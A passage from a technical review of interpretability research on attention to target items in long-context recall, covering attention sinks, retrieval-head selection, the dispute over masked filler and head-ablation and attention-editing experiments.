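Figures from Zhu and colleagues show how much excluding the sink can change the result. One head in Llama-3.2-3B gave a relevant document 0.345 of its attention when no other document was present and 0.185 when there were 19 others, a fall of 46%. The sink's share also fell, from 0.458 to 0.294. As a share of the attention outside the sink, the document's attention fell from 0.64 to 0.26, or by 59%, so the raw measure understated how much attention had shifted to the other documents.

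*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* uses a softer correction. It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector, then rescales the results to sum to one. Sinks tend to have short value vectors, so a large weight on a sink adds little to the head's output, and the correction makes that weight small.

Removing the sink can also hide a failure. A head with 0.97 of its attention on the sink, 0.02 on the target and 0.01 elsewhere puts very little attention on the context, yet the corrected share is 0.67. Wu and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in Mistral-7B's retrieval heads, which attended mostly to the first token when the model made up an answer. When the model copied the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but focused on that part. Reporting the sink's share alongside *a\** distinguishes these two failures.

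### Comparing the target with other candidates

An absolute share doesn't show whether the target beat its competitors. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, measure relative attention instead:

$$R = \frac{\text{average weight on the target's tokens}}{\text{average weight on the other candidates' tokens}}$$

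One study computes relative attention separately for key strings and value strings, measuring it from the token just before the answer. In its test, Phi-3.5-mini was given up to 100 key-value pairs and had to return the key for a given value. Relative attention peaked between layers 15 and 23 of 32. A probe's accuracy at predicting the answer's first digit from the model's activations rose mainly between layers 14 and 20, which roughly coincides with the attention peak.

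The sink does not change this ratio within a head, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. But the ratio is 20 whether the average weights are 0.1 and 0.005 or 0.001 and 0.00005, and in the second case the head may put almost no weight on the candidates. An average over many candidates can also hide one strong rival. Suppose every candidate is a single token, the target gets 0.2, one rival gets 0.4 and the other 98 candidates get nothing. $R$ is then about 50, although the rival has twice the target's weight.

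Comparing the target with its strongest competitor avoids that problem. Zhu and colleagues made this comparison in the head that attended most to the relevant document. When the model was right, the relevant document received 0.290 of the attention and the strongest irrelevant document received 0.125. When the model was wrong, the relevant document received 0.106 and the strongest irrelevant one received 0.202. The 19 irrelevant documents together received more attention than the relevant one in both cases, so only the comparison with the strongest competitor reversed between right and wrong answers.

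The same issue affects how researchers choose heads. Suppose head E gives 0.40 to the target and 0.45 to a lookalike, while head F gives 0.20 to the target and 0.02 to the lookalike. The QRscore prefers E, which ranks the wrong item first. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, propose a score that penalises attention to competitors:

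$$C_h = \frac{e^{m_h^*/t}}{e^{m_h^*/t} + \sum_c e^{m_h^c/t}}$$

Here $m_h^*$ is the head's attention mass on the relevant passage, $m_h^c$ is its mass on competitor $c$, and the constant $t$ sets how sharply the score separates them. With $t = 0.1$, E scores 0.38 and F scores 0.86.

Tran and colleagues tested the top eight heads under each rule on 15 search datasets. The difference was greatest on Quora, where the task is to find a question's duplicate among 40 candidates, many of them very similar. With Qwen3-4B, ranking quality on a 100-point scale was 61.0 with heads chosen by QRscore, 71.3 with all heads and 81.2 with contrastive heads. The QRscore heads did worse than all heads in each of the four models, while the contrastive heads did better in every model except Granite-3.2-8B. Averaged over the 15 datasets, the contrastive heads beat the QRscore heads by only 0.8 to 3.8 points. A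 list of key-value pairs resembles Quora more than an ordinary search problem, since every pair has the same format.

Another baseline is the attention the target receives when the question is uninformative. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, runs the same context with both questions and subtracts:

$$s_h = u_h(\text{real question}) - u_h(\text{uninformative question})$$

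where $u_h$ is the head's attention from the question to the target, averaged over the question's tokens. If the context comes before the question, its key vectors are the same in both runs, so the difference reflects what the question asked. Heads such as C and D in the invented example would score near zero.

### The risk of circularity

If researchers choose heads because they attend to the target, we learn nothing new by finding that those heads attend to it. Chance also inflates the attention measured on the prompts used to select the heads. Suppose that 1,000 heads all give the target 0.05 of their attention in the long run, and that each head's average over the selection prompts varies around this with a standard deviation of 0.01. The eight heads with the highest averages will give the target about 0.077 of their attention on those prompts and 0.05 on new ones.

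The bias is worse if researchers choose heads by how well their attention separates right answers from wrong ones. Among 1,024 heads whose attention is unrelated to accuracy, about 51 would pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance. Liu avoids this by choosing heads on attention alone. But the short context contains little besides the target sentence and the question, so the top eight may include heads that attend to nearby text. Those heads' attention to the target would fall in a long context whether or not the model could still find the code. Part of the drop in *a\** between short and long contexts may therefore come from how the heads were chosen.

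Held-out selection, in which researchers choose the heads on some prompts and measure their attention on others, removes the inflation due to chance. Gao and colleagues measured their margins this way. Their choice of heads was very stable, with the scores of the top 16 heads correlating at 0.96 between the two sets of questions. The chosen heads also work at longer contexts. Zhang and colleagues found that heads chosen at 32,000 tokens gave a recall of 85.2% at 128,000 tokens, compared with 85.6% for heads chosen at 128,000 tokens.

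A head can earn a positive copy score only when the model writes words from the target sentence, so the scoring rule is biased towards heads that are active when recall succeeds. New prompts can't remove this bias. Evidence that these heads matter for recall has to come from another kind of test, such as disabling them. Before disabling the heads, Wu and colleagues wrote new target sentences to use instead of the three that had identified them.

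## How well attention on the target predicts errors

In the river experiment, Liu measured *a\** and the loss in the same run of the model, so the two can be compared trial by trial.

Liu compared a short context with three kinds of long context. Within a trial, the long contexts all have the same length and the target sentence is in the same place, so only the surrounding text differs. That text is neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), competing statements in the form of the target sentence, or neutral filler masked so that the model could not attend to it. Liu tested five models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B, OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. All are far smaller than the models most people use.

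### Neutral and competing text at the same length

Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy in four of the five models, which scored 0.97 to 1.00 at up to 4,000 tokens. The fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 at 2,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored at least 0.96 at 32,000 tokens.

Competing statements of the same total length were ruinous. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of them, accuracy was 0.11 to 0.21 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.17 to 0.40 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. These are the median losses for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens:

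| Text around the target | Median loss (nats) | Probability of the correct code, relative to the short context |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Random numbers, masked | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing statements | 4.76 | 0.9% |

Rivals, the statements that give the river a different code, caused nearly all of the harm to recall. In contexts of up to 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a rival and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Liu also inserted up to five lookalikes, which never mention the river, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variance in the loss. But five is a small number, and every competing context of 4,000 tokens or more contained at least one rival, so the experiment can't show what thousands of lookalikes would do by themselves.

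Some of the fall in accuracy was unavoidable. A context of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 rival river sentences on average, and nothing in the prompt marked the target as the right one. A model that picked at random from the river sentences would be right about 2% of the time. If the target's place among them were random, no strategy could do better. The measured accuracy was 11% or more, which suggests that the target had some advantage, perhaps from where Liu placed it.

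The losses are larger than indecision would produce. If a model divided its probability evenly among the target and *n* rivals, it would lose log(*n* + 1) nats. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost roughly twice that at 2,000 tokens:

| Rivals in the context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (nats) | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |
| Loss from an even split | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | at least 1.95 |

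A model that puts most of its probability on one code, but picks the right one no more often than chance, would show this pattern. Suppose it gives one of two codes 93% of the probability and the other 7%, and the more probable code is right half the time. Its loss is 0.07 nats when that code is right and 2.66 when it is wrong. The average is 1.37, the loss measured with one rival.

### Attention and length as predictors

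Average attention on the target ranged across models from 0.51 to 0.77 in the short context and from 0.17 to 0.31 with competing statements. To test whether attention and loss are also correlated across individual trials, Liu fitted a straight line to each model's loss, once with log(1/*a\**) as the predictor and once with the log of context length. The share of variance explained, R², is 1 if the line predicts every loss exactly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average loss.

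| Model | Trials | Explained by log(1/*a\**) | Explained by log length | Slope on log(1/*a\**) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 1.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 2.75 |

These trials had contexts of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention explained 32% of the variance in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% in Llama-3.2-3B, while context length explained 2% and 3%.

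Attention is clearly the better predictor, but the comparison slightly favors it. Length varied only fourfold within each of these ranges, which limited how much it could explain. For SmolLM2-1.7B at lengths up to its limit of 8,000 tokens, the share explained by length rose to 18%, against 45% for attention. Attention is also measured during the run, at the position where the model starts its answer, whereas length is known before the run begins.

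Even the best of these fits predicts individual losses imprecisely. With an R² of 0.58, the line's typical error is 65% of the error from guessing the average every time, and with an R² of 0.35 it is 81%. The fits also predict the loss, not whether an answer is correct, so they don't show how often low attention would catch errors.

### The slope and the threshold

The logarithm in log(1/*a\**) is motivated by a hypothetical model that consists of a single copying head and gives each code a probability equal to the attention on it. If attention on the target fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the correct code's probability would fall to a third of its previous value, and the loss would rise by log 3, or 1.1 nats. A plot of this model's loss against log(1/*a\**) would have a slope of exactly 1.

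The slope for Qwen2.5-1.5B is 2.22. The same fall in attention then predicts

$$2.22 \times \log\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx 2.4 \text{ nats}$$

which leaves the correct code with 9% of its probability instead of 33%. All five models have slopes above 1. The slopes differ too much for a general law, and the models also split the code into different numbers of tokens.

A straight line is only a rough description, however. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until *a\** fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in the short context, and then rose steeply. If attention falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the drop to 0.35 adds almost no loss, the 2.4 nats must build up between 0.35 and 0.2, which would require a slope of about 4.4.

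Liu attributes the threshold and the steep slopes to a nonlinear readout. The final softmax could supply the nonlinearity on its own. As an illustration, let the target and one rival share 0.70 of a head's attention, and let the head add ten times each weight to the logit of the corresponding code. If only these two codes are in play, the losses are:

| Attention on the target | Attention on the rival | Loss with the final softmax | Loss with pure copying |
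|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 2.13 | 1.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.05 | 1.25 |

The loss is small while the target has more attention than its rival and grows quickly once the rival overtakes it, at 0.35. Liu's threshold may be the same crossover, since a target sentence that has lost half its attention to a single rival has only as much attention as that rival. On this account, recall depends on the target's lead over its strongest rival, as in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. *a\** measures that lead only indirectly, which could be one reason it leaves some variance unexplained.

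### Contested and uncontested contexts

In contexts without a rival, Liu found that log(1/*a\**) explained only 2 to 10% of the variance in the loss. Much of its success in the full set must therefore come from distinguishing contexts with rivals from those without. Contexts with rivals have low attention on the target and large losses, so any measure that separates the two groups will look like a good predictor. For example, counting the river sentences in the prompt would separate them without examining the model's internals.

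Liu reports that the number of rivals adds at most 0.04 to R² once attention is accounted for. The study doesn't report how much attention adds once the number of rivals is accounted for, which would be more informative.

Without rivals, the models made almost no errors for attention to predict. Mean losses in those contexts ranged from 0.02 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.34 in Llama-3.2-3B. The low R² shows that attention doesn't track small fluctuations in the probability of a correct answer. It doesn't show whether attention would predict serious failures caused by something other than a rival.

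Further evidence comes from Liu's plot of 4,500 trials of Qwen2.5-1.5B with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of competing statements. Loss rises as attention falls, and the presence of rivals can't explain this because every context contains them. The number of rivals probably doesn't explain it either, because it grows in proportion to length, and length explained only 2% of the variance in this range. Attention seems to provide information that a count of rivals would miss, most likely which of the many river sentences the model has selected.

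For errors without contradictory statements one has to look elsewhere, for instance to the document search by Gollapudi and colleagues. Their results for collections of intermediate size fill in the decline between the two extremes:

| Documents in the context | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant document's share of the attention output in layer 19 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
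| Model names the right document | 95.8% | 75.2% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |

The two rows fall together as the collection grows, but so would anything else that worsens with size. Because they are averages over whole collections, they don't show which queries fail at a given size. At 5,000 documents, at least one head in the layer still scored the right document highest for 33% of the queries, while the model named the right document for only 18.8%, so for some queries the model named a different document even though a head had scored the right one highest.

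The same experiment suggests that no single threshold holds for all models. After Gollapudi and colleagues scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the collection's size, the model named the right document among 10,000 about 17% of the time, although that document received only 0.019 of the layer's attention. Liu's threshold of 0.35 comes from eight selected heads in one model.

Liu did not intervene on *a\**, so the evidence is only predictive. It also comes from one synthetic task, in which the model must copy a code exactly. Both limits matter for the disagreement over whether length alone harms performance.

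### The dispute over masked filler

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Liu's. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the information needed and the question in short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, without an error, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

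"Perfect retrieval" in the title refers to this recitation. It shows that the model could find the text when asked to repeat it, but not how much attention the text received in the other run, when the model was solving the problem.

Irrelevant text might still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced it with spaces and then masked it. With masking, the model can attend only to the problem and the question, as in the short version, but the two remain far apart because the position numbers still count the hidden tokens. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 points for each of two open models with 30,000 masked tokens. Du and colleagues concluded that length does harm even without distraction.

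Their own results give a reason to doubt that masking is the gentler condition. For Llama-3.1-8B at 30,000 tokens, hiding the filler did more damage than leaving spaces in view:

| Task | Accuracy in the short version | Drop with visible spaces | Drop with masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | 48 points | 50.0 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | 7 points | 19.6 points |
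| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | 19.4 points | 50.0 points |

Liu repeated the masking on MMLU with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. The effect is therefore real, but its cause is disputed. To test the cause, Liu ran a control that Du and colleagues had not. It kept the same neutral filler at the same positions and compared the model's recall when it could attend to the filler with its recall when the filler was masked.

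In Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, accuracy on the river task was 0.96 to 0.99 with the filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked. The distance between the target and the question is identical in both conditions, so it can't explain the drop. Liu attributes the drop to the gap that masking creates, a long run of position numbers with no tokens the model can attend to, which it never encounters in training. Du and colleagues also suspect a bias from training towards the positions models have seen most. The two accounts are similar but differ on whether to call the result an effect of length. Liu's view is better supported for recall, since accuracy stays high at the same length when the filler is visible.

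The size of the effect varies between models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B masking cost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats, compared with 1.20 in the 1.5B model.

Competition from filler can't explain the errors in the masked condition, because masked filler receives no attention. Masking removes filler from the denominator of the softmax, so if the target's attention score stayed the same, its share of the attention could only rise, and recall should have improved. So the gap either lowers the target's score relative to the other visible tokens or disrupts a later step.

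Liu's control doesn't dispose of all the evidence. In another test, Du and colleagues put the spaces first and the problem directly before the question, so that there was no gap between them and nothing was hidden. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B. Spaces may be harmful in their own right, since thousands of them in a row are hardly normal text. On MMLU, Liu measured the following accuracies for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 4,096 tokens in each of the padded conditions:

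| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces, visible | 36.0% |

The spaces did not cause this harm at 2,048 tokens. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens.

Du and colleagues' first experiments tested ordinary visible text at greater lengths, using essays by the programmer Paul Graham as padding. These are fairly close to neutral filler, because an essay on startups doesn't resemble a school mathematics problem. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.6% with no padding to 35.5% with 26,250 tokens of it. When the model first recited the problem and then solved it from a fresh, short prompt, it scored 66.7% at the same length. The model could evidently find the problem, but it solved it much less well with the essays in the same prompt.

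Longer contexts therefore seem to do little harm when the model only has to copy an item, but they can reduce accuracy when it has to reason with one. Liu allows for this difference and limits the claim to retrieval. But longer contexts don't always harm reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added up the numbers without a mistake at every length, although the prompts were padded only with spaces.

*Back to the Question* (2026) ran a similar control on models that take images. It replaced each distracting image with a black one of the same size, which keeps the number and positions of the image tokens but removes their content. This greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks, so most of the harm there came from what the images showed. More of the loss remained on a fourth benchmark, MIMIC, which suggests that length played a larger part there.

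### Tasks where attention and accuracy come apart

Two studies from 2026 found that errors were not associated with low attention on the relevant material. Both averaged attention much more broadly than Liu did, and a broad average can be a poor predictor. For example, Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that how fast a model's mean attention declines with distance doesn't predict how well it recalls facts compared with other models.

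*Why Can't They Remember?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take recorded conversations as input. The user's first turn is spoken over a background sound, such as rain or a car horn, and the later turns contain only speech. At the end, the model answers a written multiple-choice question, with four options, about what the sound was. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 0.70 when the question came right after the first turn to 0.56 after a 16-turn conversation. Its accuracy on a spoken fact from the same first turn fell less, from 0.92 to 0.84.

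In each layer, Xiao and colleagues subtracted the average attention on the user's later turns from the attention on the first turn. The difference was mostly negative in four-turn conversations and mostly positive, at 0.005 to 0.010, in 16-turn ones. As conversations grew longer, attention on the first turn therefore rose relative to the later turns, while accuracy fell.

The difference between attention on the first turn and attention on a later turn can rise even as attention on the first turn falls sharply. If the first turn gets 0.10 and a later turn 0.12, the difference is −0.02. If a longer conversation reduces these shares to 0.03 and 0.022, the difference is +0.008, although the first turn has lost 70% of its attention. The comparison is also between conversations of different lengths, so it can't show whether the model attended less to the first turn in the conversations where it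 failed.

Xiao and colleagues did compare failures with successes on a second measure, the number of turns needed to cover 90% of the model's attention. At 16 turns, this number was 10.15 for failures and 10.25 for successes. But it measures only how widely attention is spread, so a model that concentrates on the wrong turn scores the same as one that concentrates equally on the right turn.

The task differs from Liu's in ways that matter more. The sound and the speech share the same stretch of audio, so attention on the first turn may be attention to the words. No other turn has a background sound, so the target has no rival, and attention also explained little in Liu's contexts without rivals. In failed conversations of 16 turns, information about the sound often still reached the last position, where a probe could identify the sound from the model's activations 48% of the time, compared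 with 10% by chance. Multiplying the attention on the first turn by up to eight corrected few of the failures, about as many as doing the same to a random turn. For this task, attention to the first turn does not seem to be the cause of the failures.

The correlation is reversed in the other study, Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026). They asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often say no when X is false. For questions with a false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim. This share was higher for wrong answers than for right ones in all ten models, and statistically significantly so in nine. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, it was 0.071 for wrong answers and 0.038 for right ones. Longer claims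 did not explain the difference.

To answer correctly, the model only has to recognize that the question repeats the user's statement. Whether the claim in that statement is true doesn't matter, so the model shouldn't base its answer on the claim. Many models checked the facts anyway. They answered correctly on 25.1% of the false claims when their written reasoning included a fact-check, compared with 75.8% when it did not. Instructing them not to check facts raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for phrases such as "I believe" and "I think". High attention on the claim is plausibly a sign that the model is checking whether the claim is true instead of answering the question.

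Nguyen and Salim also reduced attention to the claim while the models wrote their answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4% on true and false claims combined, and it remained almost as good at judging whether the claims were true. In eight of the other models, accuracy changed by about a point or less, and Llama 3.2 3B got slightly worse. So attention to the claim contributed to the errors in one model, and in the rest the correlation may come from something that affects both attention and errors.

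The timing of the measurement also differs from Liu's. Nguyen and Salim averaged attention over every head and layer at the end of the prompt. Most of the models then wrote out some reasoning before answering, whereas in Liu's task the code comes next. Their measure therefore shows what a model attends to as it starts on a problem, which can be long before it reaches the token that decides the answer.

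## Removing attention from the target pair

Liu's correlations can't show whether low attention on the target causes wrong answers or only accompanies them. If low attention is a cause, removing attention from the target should make recall fail. Most experiments that test this switch off whole attention heads, and a few change individual attention weights while the model runs.

### Switching off retrieval heads

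Wu and colleagues switched off the 20 heads with the highest copy scores in Llama-2-7B-80K, a Llama 2 model with further training on long texts. The model then scored 63.6 out of 100 on the needle test, compared with 94.7 when they switched off 20 random heads. With about 50 retrieval heads off, roughly 5% of all the model's heads, scores fell below 50.

The errors changed as Wu and colleagues removed more heads. The target sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. At first the model recalled only parts of it, such as the sandwich without the park. Later it produced fluent, made-up alternatives, such as going to the beach. Wu and colleagues infer that each head retrieves a piece of the sentence, so weaker heads can partly make up for the loss of stronger ones.

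*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* repeats the test with random codes, which the model must reproduce exactly. It switches off every head that its detection rule found, and then the same number of random heads:

| Model | Heads switched off | Accuracy, all heads on | Retrieval heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 100% | 58% | 100% |

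Qwen still answered more than half of the prompts correctly, presumably with heads that the rule had missed.

Turning off random heads is a control, since any damage to a model might lower its score. It made little or no difference on simple recall, but it lowered scores on harder tasks. Wu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B solved 45.1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning. This fell to 2.0% with 100 retrieval heads off and to 21.3% with 100 random heads off. Over half of the loss from turning off retrieval heads could therefore be due to general damage.

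### Removing a single head

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, trace recall in Llama-3.1-8B to pairs of heads that work in sequence. A "gather" head in layer 16 copies the content of each list item to its last token, often a line break. An "aggregate" head in layer 17 then attends from the end of the prompt to those tokens and picks out the relevant one. Bick and colleagues observed this pattern in multiple-choice questions. If the model reads key-value lists the same way, a measure of *a\** that counts only attention on the value's digits will miss the attention on the line break after them.

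The tests of both heads used dictionaries with entries such as "scallops:84" and 1,000 prompts for each dictionary size. With 20 pairs, the intact model was right 85.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. The aggregate head mattered more as the dictionary grew.

The gather head and the aggregate head are not always the most important ones. In another test with 20 pairs, the prompt ended without a space and the model had to choose among the values in the dictionary. Removing one head in layer 12 cut accuracy to 42.1%, but neither of these two heads was among the 50 whose removal lowered accuracy the most. Bick and colleagues found that even a space at the end of the prompt changed how much individual heads mattered.

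A single head can become indispensable once the heads that could compensate for its loss are removed. Bick and colleagues cut off the model's later layers and, in the last two remaining layers, removed every head except the gather head and the aggregate head. This reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowered the score to about 25%, which is chance level on four-option questions.

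Removing one head from a full model may change nothing, even if that head normally contributes. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* disabled part of the matching in each of OLMo's 30 strongest retrieval heads, one at a time, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The task was easy enough that the model could still do it after any one of these changes.

### Why deleting a head removes more than attention

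A head's output includes content from everything it attends to. With $T$ for the target's tokens, it is

$$h = \Big( \sum_{j \in T} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \notin T} a_j v_j \Big) W_O$$

Switching off the head removes both sums. To test the attention on the target alone, an experimenter would remove only the first. Take a head with 0.5 of its attention on the target, 0.3 on the attention sink and 0.2 on other text:

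| Edit | Target | Sink | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Switch off the head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the target's weights to zero after the softmax | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Hide the target before the softmax | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Even the two narrower edits differ. Hiding the target doubles the attention weight on everything else, so a wrong answer could result from losing the target or from the extra weight on a competing item.

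The second sum can matter even when it carries no information about the target. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studies models that count how often a character occurs in a text. In one case, the researchers replaced the values a head reads with one fixed value vector from a character outside the count, which restored every first-token prediction of the intact model. The head had apparently been making a roughly constant contribution that later layers relied on, and deleting the head had also removed that contribution.

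*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares a head's attention with its output more directly. The paper puts irrelevant text before a question that the model can answer from memory. For example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. Stopping the middle-layer heads from attending to the irrelevant text from the last position raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. Replacing the same heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text reversed 41 to 90% of the drop. Most of the harm that this replacement undid therefore didn't depend on the heads attending to the irrelevant text from that position. The text probably affected them through earlier layers, which change the vectors that these heads read and the queries they read with.

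Altering a model's position codes can disturb attention without deleting a head's output. RoPE rotates the entries of query and key vectors at different speeds and leaves value vectors alone. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* set the 32 slowest of the 128 entries to zero in OLMo's top 30 retrieval heads, which changes where the heads attend but not what each token passes on. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18%, but only to 98% when the 32 entries were chosen at random. Zeroing 16 slow entries reduced accuracy to 89% in the retrieval heads and had no effect in other heads from the same layers. This smaller change also barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text. For OLMo, these results are better evidence than whole-head deletion that recall depends on where the retrieval heads attend.

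### Editing the attention weights

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, edited the weights directly. They tested RecurrentGemma-2B, which has attention in eight of its 26 layers, each reaching back up to 2,048 tokens. The other layers are recurrent and, like linear attention, keep only a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. The model had to find the Dolores Park sentence in essays by Paul Graham, in 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens.

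Michalak and Abreu used four edits:

| Edit | Weights on the target's tokens | Weights on all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only | Unchanged | Zero |
| Omit | Zero | Unchanged |
| Binary | All set to their average | Zero |
| Null | Zero | Zero |

A model works in two phases, and Michalak and Abreu edited them separately. While reading the prompt, it computes key and value vectors for every token and stores them. While generating the answer, it produces one token at a time and attends to the stored vectors. These are the scores for each combination:

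| Edit while generating | No edit while reading | Omit | Only | Binary | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 63.0% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 68.8% |
| Omit | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Only | 85.7% | 53.0% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Binary | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The scores include partial credit, so an answer of just "eat a sandwich" gets a fifth of the marks. All 100 prompts use the same target sentence, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

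The fall from 50.3% to 3.7% with Omit is the clearest evidence that this model needs attention on the target. Omit leaves all other attention in place, and the recurrent layers have processed the target sentence, but they can't supply the target. Michalak and Abreu got the same result from a cruder test that turned off every attention head during generation. RecurrentGemma-2B, its 9B version and Jamba-Mini-1.6, another hybrid model, all scored zero. Repeating the context and the question in the prompt didn't help.

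Keeping only the target's weights raised the score to 85.7%. This edit removes the other tokens' value vectors from the heads' outputs, where they had evidently been interfering with recall. It doesn't rescale the target's weights, so it doesn't directly increase *a\**. If the ten prompt lengths were evenly spaced, the target lay more than 2,048 tokens back in nearly a fifth of the prompts, so 85.7% may be close to the highest score that direct lookup could achieve.

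Some of the gain may be specific to this model, though. Removing all attention while the model was reading, with generation left unedited, also raised the score, to 68.8%. The unedited model seems to do badly enough on this task that quite different edits improve its score.

Other experiments find that removing attention from irrelevant text can help. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) reports that deleting a model's stored vectors for irrelevant tokens can improve accuracy on long contexts. Kukreja and colleagues blocked attention to irrelevant text in about ten selected heads per model, and this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to that text on four tasks.

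In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used prompts in which a value changes several times and only the latest is correct, so the earlier values are rivals. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, they switched off the attention heads that most promoted old values, having chosen those heads on separate examples. This corrected 38.4% of the answers that had given an old value, compared with 8.7% when they switched off random heads from the same layers.

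### The same attention mass, arranged differently

Only and Binary both set every weight outside the target to zero. Binary also replaces the weights on the target's tokens with their average, which leaves their total the same as with Only. Yet the score is 85.7% with Only and 3.7% with Binary, so the difference must come from how attention is distributed over the target's tokens.

Suppose the target has 20 tokens and receives 0.60 of a head's attention. The next word of the answer gets 0.505, and each of the other 19 tokens gets 0.005. Averaging over the target gives each token 0.03. The sum is still 0.60, but the head now passes on an equal blend of all 20 tokens, which doesn't indicate which word comes next.

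Michalak and Abreu saw such a peak when they looked at the weights at the start of generation. It was on the token that the model had to produce next. They suspect that it moves along the sentence as the answer proceeds, and they consider their version of Binary inadequate for that reason. The result is nevertheless informative about *a\**. In the first layer that the edits reach, *a\** is the same with Only, with Binary and with no edit, but the scores are 85.7%, 3.7% and 50.3%. (In later layers the weights may differ, because the edits change the vectors that those layers receive.)

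### Attention while reading the prompt

Disabling attention during reading did no harm when generation was unedited. When the model could attend only to the target during generation, disabling attention during reading cut the score from 85.7% to 17.0%. Michalak and Abreu conclude that the model must attend to the text around the target in at least one of the two phases. However, with both edits in place, the attention layers have no access to the question, which could explain most of the failure.

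*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) finds a larger role for the reading phase in models that take images as well as text. It sets the attention weights of the top 5% of retrieval heads (58 heads) in Qwen3-VL-8B to zero. Doing this during both reading and generation hurt performance much more than doing it during generation alone. On contexts of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, switching off heads identified at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy to 9.1% for text and 0.0% for images.

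This could be because RecurrentGemma's recurrent layers can carry information from one token to the next while its attention is off, whereas a standard transformer can do this only through attention. That includes the copying that links the digits 4821 to the river. A model also looks up the first token of the answer at the last position of the prompt, so an edit that begins after the prompt comes too late to affect that lookup.

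### Removing attention at one position

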